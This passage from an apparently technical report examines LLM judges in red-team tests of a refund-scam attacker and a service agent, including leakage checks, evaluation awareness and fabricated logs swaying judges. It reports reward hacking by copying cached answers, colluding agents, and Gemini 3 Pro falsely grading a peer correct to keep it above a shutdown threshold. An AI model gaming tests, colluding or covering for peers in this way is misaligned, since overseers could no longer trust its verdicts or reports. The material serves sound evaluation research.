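Owiredu-Ashley didn't run a version with visible scores, and no published study appears to have compared the same attacker with and without them. The comparison would be fairly simple, as long as people check the successes. Suppose the judge counts 20 of 100 refund attempts as successes when the scores are hidden, and reviewers confirm 18. With visible scores, it counts 35 and reviewers confirm 22. The attacker has then gained 4 more real refunds, but false acceptances have risen from 2 to 13. From the judge's count alone, all 15 additional successes would look real.

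Until someone runs that experiment, the choice depends on the purpose of the test. To estimate how the target would perform with ordinary customers, the designer should withhold the scores from the attacker but let it see what a customer would see, including whether the refund arrives. To find as many weaknesses as possible, the designer can show the attacker one judge's scores and report the results from a second judge, whose scores the attacker never sees. The second judge may make some of the same mistakes as the first, so people should still check a sample of the attacks judged successful.

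### When the target can tell it is in a test

A target can suspect a test even if it never sees the attacker's instructions. The customer might be called Test User, the order number might be 12345, or the refund tool might give the same reply to every request. The target may then refuse requests it would grant in the real shop, or become more generous because no real money is at stake. Evaluation awareness is the usual name for the question of whether a model behaves differently because it knows someone is evaluating it.

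*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) separates this from exploiting a test's mechanics, in which an agent comes across a weakness in the scoring software while working on the task, as the agent that copied answers from cached files did. The two problems need different remedies, because file permissions can stop an agent from reading the answers but won't make a fake shop look real.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* doesn't measure evaluation awareness, and rates from other models and settings would be a poor guide to a particular service agent. A builder can measure the effect by sending the target the same recorded customer messages in two versions of the shop, one with an obvious sign of a test and one without. The messages should come from honest customers as well as attackers. Suppose the target grants 20 of 100 dishonest requests and 95 of 100 honest ones in the realistic shop, but only 8 dishonest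 and 70 honest ones in the obvious test. The sign has made the target more cautious with everyone, but a test with only dishonest requests would have made it look better at spotting fraud.

This trial measures only the effect of the sign the builder added. If the realistic shop also contains signs the builder hasn't noticed, the target may behave unusually in both versions.

### Planting a marker

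In a marker check for leakage, the builder adds a unique string to one agent's private information and searches for it everywhere else, as Mazumder and colleagues did with their identifiers. In the refund test, the builder could add an invented case number to the shop's internal note, another to the attacker's plan and a third to the rubric. The software would then search every other agent's messages, tool calls and files for each number. If the numbers differ from run to run, a match also shows which run the information came from.

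The markers should look ordinary, because the target could infer from a string such as "LEAK-TEST-7" in the shop's note that it is being tested.

The reviewer also has to check where a marker first appears. If the service agent mentions the case number and the attacker then repeats it, the target has disclosed its own secret, which is a legitimate result of the test. If the number is already in the attacker's opening message, the attacker got it some other way.

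Not finding a marker is weaker evidence than finding one. In another part of AgentCollabBench, agents were supposed to pass a marker on unchanged. On average, it got 94% of the way through the team with Qwen, but only 63% with Llama. Markers can disappear even when agents are meant to pass them on, so a secret can also influence an agent that never repeats its marker. Searching the full text the software sends to each model is therefore better than searching only the replies, because it catches information the model received but didn't mention.

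Detecting a rare leak also takes many runs. If a leak occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 runs and a leak rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%, so 100 clean runs don't rule out a leak rate of a few percent.

### Changing only the secret

A second check can detect paraphrased information. The builder runs the test again with different private information and keeps everything else the same. If an agent has no access to that information, its behaviour shouldn't depend on it.

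For example, the shop's note could let staff override the 30-day limit if the delivery was late in one set of 50 runs, and if the packaging was damaged in another 50. If the attacker's opening message claims a late delivery in 31 of the first 50 runs but only 4 of the others, the attacker almost certainly has access to the note, even if it never quotes it. One run of each version wouldn't be enough, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

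The comparison should use only the opening message, because the target's replies may depend on the note and the attacker may legitimately learn from them.

To check for a leak in the other direction, the builder can replay a fixed set of customer messages to the target and change only the attacker's private instruction. In half the runs, the instruction is to obtain a refund the customer isn't entitled to, and in the other half it is to ask about the returns policy. Because the messages are the same, any difference beyond chance in how often the target refuses means the instruction is reaching it.

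The marker check needs only a text search, so the software can do it in every run. The changed-secret check needs many extra runs, so it makes most sense before the main test and again whenever someone changes the prompts, the memory or the files the agents can use.

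## Deciding what the judge may see

The judge is harder to isolate than the attacker or the target, because seeing either too little or too much can lead it to the wrong verdict. Suppose the service agent in the refund test reveals half of the shop's internal note in its third message and the other half in its sixth, then refuses the refund in its tenth. A judge that reads only the tenth message misses the disclosure. In another run, the agent only forwards the request for review, but the log contains the line "refund request: success". A judge that reads the log may wrongly conclude that the customer received a refund.

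*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, reports that judges differ on whether an attack succeeded when the reply refuses the final request but still contains useful intermediate information. When three judges had to agree, success rates fell most for the attack methods whose own judges had been the most permissive.

### The same video with different logs

The most direct evidence on the second problem comes from systems that make videos. A planner writes a list of shots, a generator produces a clip, and a judge sends the clip back if it doesn't meet the request. Some of these systems also show the judge the execution trace, a log of the plan and the tool calls. *Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) tested whether such text changes a judge's verdict on a question that can be answered only from the images.

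Each clip was supposed to show two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. In the failed clips the second event was missing, so she only held the mug. Xu labelled each clip from six frames and discarded the ambiguous clips, which left 50 with the second event and 59 without it. The judges saw 16 frames per clip, so Xu could have missed a very brief event that was visible to them.

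The frames stayed the same while Xu added narration, an execution log or a subtitle burned into the picture. The table shows how often the judges accepted the 59 failed clips when the added text falsely claimed that the second event had happened:

| Judge | No text | Narration | Subtitle | Log | Log, with an instruction to use only the frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 37% | 19% | 78% | 63% |
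| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 19% | 47% | 54% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 7% | 17% | 10% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 15% | 27% | 14% | 12% |

The false log included a line reporting that an automatic check had found both events, so the Qwen judges were relying on a fabricated check as well as a list of tool calls. Telling them to ignore the text helped, but they still accepted 41% to 63% of the failures.

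Logs could also make the judges reject correct clips. When the log described a different event, the share of correct clips accepted fell from 96% to 8% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 82% to zero for the 32-billion-parameter judge.

Xu concludes that the added text has essentially no effect on leading commercial judges. This holds for the log in the main test, although GPT-5.5 was tested on only 34 failed clips and Claude Opus 5 on only 10. It holds less well elsewhere, since a false subtitle more than doubled GPT-5.4-mini's false acceptances. In a separate test of whether two shots showed the same person, Claude Opus 5 accepted all 17 correct pairs without a log, but rejected 4 of them when given a log containing the claim that a new character had replaced the first.

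A simple model explains why failures that come close to success are the most exposed. Let ℓ be the log-odds that the judge would accept the clip from the frames alone, and *w* the push from the text. The text then raises the chance of acceptance by

σ(ℓ + *w*) − σ(ℓ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

With *w* = 3, a judge's probability of accepting a clip rises to 82% if it was originally 18%, but only to about 4% if it was originally 0.2%.

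The results for real videos that plainly showed a different action fit this model, since a false log raised acceptance by at most 20 percentage points. But the model also predicts that clear images should prevent a contradictory log from causing correct clips to be rejected. Instead, such a log cut the acceptance of correct real videos from 80–89% to 10–21%.

### Failures that passed before any repair

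Xu then simulated a repair loop that began with 36 failed clips. This time the initial log contained only the request, the plan, and a line recording that the generator had returned "status: success", with no claim that anyone had checked the clip.

The loop ran for up to four rounds. In each, the judge looked at the clip and the log. If it rejected the clip, a planner could generate a new one, add narration, or have the judge check the clip again and write the result in the log. New clips came from a labelled pool, so the true result was always known, and they showed the missing event 85% of the time.

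With the 8-billion-parameter judge and a language model as the planner, all 36 clips ended with a pass, but only 10 (28%) showed the event. The judge had accepted the other 26 on first viewing, before the planner could act. In the remaining 10 cases, the planner made 13 decisions, chose a new clip each time, and always ended with a correct one.

No agent had tried to cheat. The planner never used the easy options that would have changed only the text, and the log correctly recorded that the generator had returned a file. The judge treated a record that a tool had finished as evidence that the woman had drunk from the mug. The generator returns the same status for good and bad clips, so the logged status can't be used to tell them apart.

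A better planner couldn't have solved the problem either, because a clip that passes the judge's first check never goes to repair. If the judge accepts a share α₀ of the failing clips on that check, the true pass rate can't exceed 1 − α₀, which here is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. It can be lower, since the judge may also accept a repaired clip that still fails.

### What a larger judge did and did not fix

With the same plain log, the 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 9 of the 36 failures on first review, while the smaller judge accepted 26. The larger judge was much less likely to mistake a plan and a tool status for a finished result. When the planner always generated a new clip after a rejection, the true pass rate was 75%.

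The 32-billion judge did far worse when the log contained another model's verdict. Developers often run a lightweight check during the work, leave its result in the log, and use a stronger judge at the end. To imitate this, Xu added the 8-billion judge's verdict on each initial clip to the log. The 32-billion judge then accepted 25 of the 36 failures the first time it saw them, and the true pass rate fell to 31%.

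Xu's formula for this inheritance of errors is

false-acceptance rate = α + *p*(1 − α)β,

where α is the final judge's own rate, β is the checker's rate, and *p* is the chance that the final judge adopts a false pass it would otherwise have caught. The published estimate is *p* = 0.92. It starts from α = 0.08, the larger judge's rate with frames alone, and so blames the checker for the effect of the plain log as well. Starting from the 25% that the judge accepted with the plain log gives about 0.82. Both estimates assume that the two judges make their own errors independently, which is doubtful for models from the same family. Even so, the stronger judge mostly repeated the mistakes it was there to catch.

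### Matching the evidence to the question

Xu's remedy, least-privilege judging, is to label each requirement with the kind of evidence that can show whether it was met, and to give the judge only that evidence. A judge checking what happens in a clip receives the frames, with any captions blurred out. A judge checking how the agent worked, such as whether it wrote a plan before generating the clip, receives the log.

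With this arrangement, the 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 5 of the 36 failures on first review, and the 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 3. The true pass rates rose to 86% and 92%, respectively. With the smaller judge, the average cost of repair tripled because the system replaced failed clips that it had previously passed. On four questions about the agent's process, accuracy stayed at 100% on three and fell from 93% to 89% on the fourth.

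A builder can divide the refund test in the same way:

| Question | Evidence for the judge | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer receive a refund? | The shop's payment record | Both agents' statements about a refund |
| Did the target reveal the internal note? | The note and all of the target's messages | The attacker's plan and its notes on what it learned |
| Did the target check the purchase date first? | The tool calls and their results, in order | The target's later account of what it checked |

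An ordinary program can answer the first question by looking up the payment, so that question doesn't need a model. The second needs every message from the target, because the disclosure may be spread over several of them. Dividing access by question is stricter than the judge's general permissions, which cover the whole test.

### How far the video result applies to conversations

In a video system, the frames and the log are separate files, but in a conversation, one message can be a claim for one question and evidence for another. For example, "I have refunded your purchase" doesn't prove that any money moved, but it does prove that the agent promised a refund. If the objective is to make the target write something forbidden, its reply is the outcome, so removing it would leave nothing to judge.

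A tool's status may also be more informative than the video generator's was. If the refund tool returns "success" only after the bank has accepted the payment, the status is good evidence. If it returns "success" when the request enters a queue, it is as uninformative as the video generator's status. A builder has to find out what "success" means for each tool.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides some evidence of the same weakness outside video generation. Two web-browsing agents had nearly the same true success rate, but the judges overestimated it by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points for the agent that wrote confident, manipulative reasoning.

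Xu's percentages are a poor guide to any particular conversation test because the judges that relied on the log all came from the Qwen family, the sample was small, and the repair loop was simulated. Conversation judges may be more or less susceptible, which a builder can check with the changed-claim test described below.

### One reply, the whole transcript, or a cleaned record

Owiredu-Ashley chose the narrowest view, in which each judge scores the current reply without seeing earlier rounds or scores. An attacker's cheerful thanks for a refund or an earlier verdict can't influence a judge that never sees them. But a judge can't score a reply such as "Yes, the second option you mentioned is fine" without seeing the question.

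Scoring each reply alone also limits what the experiment can show about gradual failure. Three of the four successful attacks came in the first round, and in the other conversations the scores settled near refusal. Owiredu-Ashley takes this as a sign that sustained pressure didn't gradually weaken the targets' refusals. The judges could detect replies becoming more harmful, but not several moderate replies that together add up to a harmful answer. The low later scores suggest there was little to add up in these 15 conversations, but missing such combinations could be a serious problem with a target that often gives partial answers.

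ProofAgent Harness, the testing tool described by Bousetouane, takes the opposite approach. Its judges, called jurors, read the complete transcript after the last turn. For each quality they score, they also mark every turn on a scale from pass to fail and cite supporting evidence. Reading the whole transcript lets them notice a disclosure spread over several messages, and the marks for each turn let a reviewer check which turn led to the score.

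The jurors also receive "defect hints", which the software records during the run. One hint flags an agent that says it used a tool when the log contains no such call. In the refund test, this would help jurors catch an invented refund. But a hint is also an earlier verdict, like the initial check in the video loop, and a juror may accept a wrong hint without checking it. A builder can test for this by adding false hints to a few transcripts.

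A judge that reads more can still miss what matters. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists three errors judges can make when comparing full records of agents' work. They may prefer the longer record, overlook a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or miss a wrong value passed to a real tool. In the refund test, a judge making the last error could give an agent credit for a refund of $0.

*Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence in which an agent marks suspicious material with special tags and sends it for a security check. Before GPT-4o-mini judges whether an attack succeeded, a cleaning step removes the defence tags and raw tool results from the record so that the defence's warnings don't mislead the judge.

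Removing the tags makes sense, because the judge could easily mistake a warning that an attack is under way for proof that the defence stopped it. Removing the tool results is riskier, since they may be the only independent record of what the agent did. The judge's instructions add to this risk because, for one of the four stages at which attacks enter, they list the agent's own confirmation among the signs of a successful attack, with "successfully" and "verified" as key words. At that stage, the cleaning can remove the evidence that an action failed and leave the agent's claim that it succeeded.

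Yu and colleagues tested their defence with parts of it removed, but they didn't test the judge with and without the cleaning, so their results can't show whether the cleaning made the verdicts more accurate.

In a conversation test, showing the jurors the full transcript is the better starting point when harm can build up over several turns. Showing them a single reply is enough when each reply is a complete attempt. If both kinds of failure matter, the builder can collect a verdict from each method and have a person read the runs where the verdicts differ.

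### When someone questions the verdict

A judge can also receive new text after it has decided. Dutta and Moharir (*Stability vs. Manipulability*, June 2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each choose the better of two answers for 100 prompts. Repeating the request word for word changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none.

The researchers then challenged the verdicts by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed, or arguing for one of the answers. When the challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of the verdicts changed. Citing experts was the most effective, at 74%. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals moved away from them. The judges' stated confidence didn't help identify which verdicts would change, because it was never below 70 out of 100.

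In a second version, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to favour without regard to the first verdict, so about half of the challenges agreed with the judge. The reversal rate fell to 19.4%, but the judges did not move towards the favoured answer overall. The published rates imply that slightly fewer than half of the 116 reversals went towards it. Judges therefore reversed their verdict about as often when the challenge supported it as when the challenge opposed it.

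Those rates also imply that opposing challenges overturned about 18% of verdicts in the second version, compared with 49% in the first. The choice of which answer to favour can't explain that gap, so neither figure is a dependable estimate for another judge. Both judges are also old by the standards of late 2026.

The study summarises the results in an Evaluation Robustness Score,

ERS = 1 − (0.5 × PS + 0.5 × DS),

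where PS is the share of verdicts that change after a challenge and DS is any net movement towards the favoured answer, compared with a neutral request. A score of 1 means that challenges had no effect. In the first version, every reversal was also a move towards the favoured answer, so both terms were about 0.49 and the score was 0.51. In the second, PS was 0.194 and DS was zero, which gives 0.903. The second score looks reassuring, but a judge that reversed every verdict without favouring either answer would still score 0.5. It is clearer to report PS and DS separately.

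The attacker in a loop normally can't argue with the judge, but other parts of the process can. When ProofAgent's jurors disagree by more than a set amount, they can see one another's reasoning and vote again. This may correct a mistake or produce the kind of reversal that Dutta and Moharir found. The software should keep the first vote and record which evidence led to any change. A person who doubts a verdict can give the same evidence to a fresh instance of the judge instead of asking the original judge whether it is sure.

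### Changing only the claim

A builder can measure how much a judge relies on claims by holding the outcome fixed and changing only the text that describes it. For the refund test, this takes 100 finished runs, 50 in which the customer received the money and 50 in which the request only entered a queue. The failed runs should be close failures like these, because a judge is unlikely to mistake a flat refusal for a refund.

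The builder makes three versions of each run. All three contain the same conversation and the same payment record. One has no closing statement about the outcome, another ends with the agent's statement that the refund went through, and the third ends with its statement that the refund did not go through. The payment record has to be there, because without it the agent's claim may be the only evidence, and it would then be reasonable for the judge to use it. Each version goes to a fresh instance of the judge, in random order. An invented result might look like this:

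| Runs that the judge counted as refunds | No claim | Claim of success | Claim of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 runs without a refund | 5 | 21 | 3 |
| 50 runs with a refund | 47 | 49 | 34 |

A false claim of success raises the false-acceptance rate from 10% to 42%. A false claim of failure lowers the acceptance of real refunds from 94% to 68%. An average over all runs could hide these errors because they move it in opposite directions.

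The builder should also count how many individual verdicts change. Suppose that, in the 50 runs without a refund, the claim of success turns 17 rejections into acceptances and 1 acceptance into a rejection, raising acceptances from 5 to 21. McNemar's test, which Dutta and Moharir also used, uses only the 18 verdicts that changed. If the claim had no effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 1 would occur by chance about once in 7,000 tests.

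Judging the version without a claim twice shows how often verdicts change when the input is identical. Adding a neutral sentence as long as the claim, such as a note on the shop's opening hours, shows whether any extra text has the same effect. If the loop also produces tool statuses, a checker's verdicts or thanks from the attacker, the builder should test each of these separately, because false subtitles had little effect on the 32-billion-parameter video judge but a false log misled it.

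The effect on the final figure depends on how often such claims occur. Suppose the attacker obtains 20 refunds in 100 attempts. With the rates in the table and no claims, the judge would report about 27 refunds. If the agent claims success in all 20 successful attempts and in 30 of the 80 failures, the judge would report about 37.

If claims change the verdict, the most reliable remedy is to remove them from the judge's material and run the test again. When the conversation would make no sense without them, the builder can compare several judges on the same runs and prefer one whose verdicts are accurate without the claims and rarely change when they are included. A judge whose verdict never changed in 50 runs could still have a true change rate of up to about 6%.

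## Why judges accept weak results

A judge can have all the evidence it needs, such as the payment record in the refund test, and still accept a weak result. It may approve nearly everything it reads, miss the same kinds of error as the target, or confuse asking for a refund with getting one. It may also be deliberately favouring one of the agents.

A stricter standard can correct a judge that approves too readily, but it won't help one that can't detect the mistake.

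### A general tendency to approve

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *Beyond Consensus*. They asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled nearly 6,000 pieces of feedback from six of the models, marking a piece invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

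Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This was hard to see in their overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On this material, a judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that approved everything without reading it (92%).

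How much this matters depends on how common failures are. If *g* is the true share of valid results, *v*⁺ the share of valid results that the judge accepts, and *v*⁻ the share of invalid results that it rejects, the judge accepts a share

*P* = *g* *v*⁺ + (1 − *g*)(1 − *v*⁻).

For the programming feedback, *P* is 94%, only 2 points above the true figure. But the same judge would report about 79 successes in a refund test where only 20 of 100 attempts really succeed. Its errors barely affect the result when failures are rare, but they can make a test useless when failures are common. The judge should do better in real refund tests, since a flat refusal is easier to recognise than plausible but wrong programming advice.

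Jain and colleagues call the pattern agreeableness, which describes the verdicts without explaining them. A judge could produce it by being unable to tell good feedback from bad, by saying yes whenever it is unsure, or both. A standard model from psychology, signal detection, separates these. It treats the judge as forming an impression of each item's quality and accepting everything above a threshold. If the impressions of valid and invalid items follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

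*d*′ = *z*(*v*⁺) − *z*(1 − *v*⁻),

where *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones has a *d*′ of about 1.08.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception in the study. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any model, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest. Its *d*′ is about 1.07, roughly the same as that of a judge that recognises 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback. It was therefore stricter than such a judge, but no better at telling valid from invalid feedback. This comparison is rough because the other judges varied around those round figures, but it suggests that judges differ largely in strictness. A builder can make a judge stricter by raising its threshold for acceptance, but the judge will then reject more good results. Improving *d*′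 takes a more capable judge or better evidence.

### Leniency that a tighter rubric didn't remove

In the work behind *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report from September 2026, a judge rated software quality from 1 to 5 and in several cases was far more generous than human experts. Vansh Wahi tried the obvious response, which was to tell the judge to be stricter.

One program reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash it. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the expert gave it 1. Another program kept listening for events for screens that no longer existed. The judge gave it 4 and the expert gave it 2. A third contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive. In that case the judge had noticed the error-handling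 code but misjudged it, so an instruction to read more carefully wouldn't have helped.

Wahi then revised the judge's instructions over six rounds and compared its scores with reference scores for 54 collections of code:

| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
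| 3 | Maximum score for programs that leak memory | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum score for programs that keep listening for events | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the rubric achieved nothing. The sixth round kept the rubric the same and only made the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi explains that a judge that writes the score first is committed to it, and then produces reasons that support it.

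The explanation is plausible, but the gain is small. The final prompt matched five more reference scores than the previous one. Even if no matches were lost, a five-to-nothing split would happen by chance about once in 16 comparisons. Average error also fell, but neither measure shows whether the remaining errors were still too generous, so the experiment is better evidence about accuracy than about leniency.

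The reference scores are also uneven. Senior engineers scored 15 of the collections, and a model adjusted to agree with them scored the other 39. The final prompt matched the reference scores for 80% of the 15 collections Wahi used to tune it, but only 41% of the rest.

### Errors shared with the judged model

A judge may also go wrong because it resembles the model it is judging. Suppose a customer bought headphones on 28 January and asks for a refund on 1 March, 32 days later in an ordinary year. The target miscounts this as 30 days and issues the refund. If the judge is the same model, it may make the same mistake and report that the target followed the policy. This can happen without either favouring the other. The overlap in wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found suggests that shared mistakes are common even between different models.

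Self-preference is a separate problem, in which a judge rates its own writing too highly. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls this self-enhancement bias, and *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists a preference for models from the judge's own family among known biases. In a related bias called preference leakage, a judge favours a model that learned from text written by the judge or a closely related model. In each case, a high score alone doesn't show bias, because the favoured model may have written the better answer, so measuring the bias requires an independent standard of quality.

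In an attack test, self-preference and a tendency to approve may bias the result in opposite directions. A judge that overrates its own model's replies may miss a successful attack and make the target look safe. When both biases are present, they can partly cancel out.

In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, ADVERSA, each target helped score its own replies, but the experiment could not measure self-judging bias. Each target had only five conversations, and most scores were near refusal, where a slight bias is hard to detect. In addition, a target's vote decided the outcome only when the other two judges disagreed.

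The Singapore data would allow a better test. They include each model's verdicts on its own feedback, along with human labels for six of the models. A researcher could check whether a judge misses more of its own mistakes than another model's, after allowing for how hard those mistakes are to spot.

### How judges do on replies to attacks

Developers often validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ratings of ordinary replies. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* reviews several studies and concludes that, on general quality, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether judges remain this reliable when the replies come from attacked models.

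The researchers tested four open models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, using five attack methods. A first judge, StrongREJECT, flagged replies as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work.

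People confirmed only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%. (The paper gives the harmful share as 78%, but its own counts show that it swapped the two percentages.)

The researchers then gave four other judges a sample of 2,746 replies, half of which people had labelled harmful. Their average accuracy was between 53% and 57%, depending on which of the paper's two figures is correct, while guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies. On replies to undisguised requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

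Changing the threshold wouldn't have solved this. For replies from Llama, a judge called JailJudge gave a harmful reply a higher score than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would again give 50%. JailJudge could barely separate harmful replies from harmless ones, whereas the Singapore judges could separate good feedback from bad to some extent.

The title overstates the result for a whole evaluation, because the sample contains only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, and 900 are obvious refusals that a judge classifies correctly. If the judge is right on 57 of the 100 difficult ones, its overall accuracy is about 96%. But the attack success rate is the share of replies that the judge flags, so it depends largely on the difficult ones. The four judges were also specialised safety classifiers, one of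 them built on Llama 2, and leading general models may do better.

### Whether the judges made the same mistakes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tested whether judges fail together. The researchers measured a fourth judge's accuracy on replies that three others had all got wrong. Judges with overall accuracies of 54%, 59% and 51% were right on only 17%, 30% and 23% of those replies. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, their accuracies should have stayed about the same.

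The researchers also measured agreement as

*S* = 1 − *H*(*p*), with *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of judges that call a reply harmful. A score of 1 means that all the judges agree, and 0 means that they are evenly split. On several of the harmful requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, which matters for anyone planning to use a panel.

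Whether the judges share specific blind spots is less clear, because a common leaning towards one verdict would have the same effect. Suppose four judges each flag 90% of harmful replies and 80% of harmless ones, and otherwise err independently. On a sample that is half harmful and half harmless, each judge is right 55% of the time. When three of them are wrong, the reply is almost certainly harmless, because nearly all their errors are on harmless replies. The fourth judge is then right only 20% of the time. These results are close to the published figures, though the judges in this example share no confusion about particular replies.

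To separate the two explanations, a researcher could look only at the harmless replies and test whether the judges wrongly flag the same ones more often than chance. If so, the judges share blind spots; otherwise, each is too quick to call a reply harmful.

### Counting an attempt as a success

Some false acceptances occur because the judge misinterprets the criterion. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, built five teams of agents, such as a travel planner and a small software company, and made one member of each team try to manipulate the others into a harmful action. In one setting, the agents debated a question and the manipulator had to convince the others of a wrong answer. The judge model counted any attempt at persuasion as a success, even when no agent changed its answer.

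The debate criterion was probably easy to misread, because a transcript in which an agent argues for answer B looks a lot like one in which it convinces the others. The two differ in what the other agents answer afterwards.

Nöther and colleagues also wrote a rule-based check that searched the relevant actions for keywords. On 100 randomly chosen runs, it agreed with human reviewers 98% of the time, compared with 80% for the judge model. A keyword check suits a benchmark with a fixed list of target actions, but it is harder to write for an objective that an agent can reach in many ways.

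A judge can also mistake a partial search for a complete one. In *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025), models reviewed the work of an agent that carried out authorised break-in tests on a practice network. The agent averaged 138 tool calls per test, too many for some of the judges to read at once, so each judge had tools for searching the record. The judge decided whether the agent had met each yes-or-no requirement.

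In some tests, the agent attacked an account that one requirement had put off limits. Several open models, acting as judges, looked at a handful of tool calls, didn't find the account in them, and passed the agent, leaving more than a hundred calls unread. Models from the leading companies usually searched the whole record for the account's name, which took fewer steps and gave the right answer. Kimi K2 performed much better than the other open models.

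A small sample can't show that something never happened. If 5 of 138 calls break a rule and a judge reads 5 calls at random, it has about an 83% chance of seeing none of the violations. A builder can reduce this error by requiring the judge to state how much of the record it searched, or by searching the record with ordinary software. The error is less likely when the requirement is that an agent must do something, because a single example is enough to show that it did.

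High overall accuracy can hide such weaknesses. In the break-in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the human experts on 85% of verdicts, more than any other judge. On a combined measure of missed and wrongly granted passes, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 when judging whether the agent had reached its goals but only 0.50 when judging whether it had worked discreetly. GPT-4.1 scored 0.78 on goals and 0.88 on discretion. Caldwell and colleagues used only three break-in records, so these differences may not hold for other tests.

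### Deliberate collusion

A judge could make any of the errors described so far without intending to. *Colosseum* studies deliberate coordination, but its findings concern the agents being judged, which worked together on tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients. The researchers used the judge, GPT-5.4 in most experiments, to rate the agents' messages for signs of collusion.

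The researchers gave two agents a private channel and measured whether the pair gained at the others' expense. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have had by choosing a different action while everyone else's actions stayed the same. The pair's advantage is

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair,

so a positive value means that the pair did better. When nobody told the pair to collude, its advantage rose for 11 of 19 models compared with a version that had no private channel. The judge's collusion rating rose by at least one point for only 2 of the 19. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, each measure rose for 15 models.

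A rise in 11 of the 19 models is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. A count of 15 or more would occur only about 1% of the time. The researchers also infer collusion from behaviour and can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

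*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes behaviour closer to that of a biased judge. It reports that every model tested sometimes acted against its instructions to protect another model. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro marked a peer's incorrect answers as correct and invented technical justifications. Its reasoning mentioned keeping the peer's score above the shutdown threshold.

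The grader was deliberately lenient, but it had no agreement with the peer. Its leniency may not reflect a special loyalty between AI systems. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models it tested, the effect was no stronger for AI peers than for people.

In both experiments, the grader knew that a low score would harm someone. A judge in a refund test doesn't need to be told what will happen to the target, so a builder can remove one reason for leniency by leaving that information out.

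### What happens over several tries

Repetition makes any of these errors more serious. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 20% of failures and a loop gives the attacker four tries. If all four fail, the chance that the judge accepts at least one of them is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, or 59%.

This assumes that the judge has the same 20% chance of error each time, that its errors are independent, and that the loop records a success as soon as the judge accepts one try. In general, with a false-acceptance rate α and *n* tries, the chance is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ:

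| Failures accepted per try | After 1 try | After 4 tries | After 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 89% |

Suppose the refund test has 100 scenarios, and the attacker can get a refund in 20 of them. The judge recognises every real success, but also has an independent 20% chance of accepting each failed try. With one try per scenario, the loop reports about 36 successes, 16 of them false. With four tries, and a scenario counted as a success if the judge accepts any of them, it reports about 67, even if the extra tries produce no more refunds.

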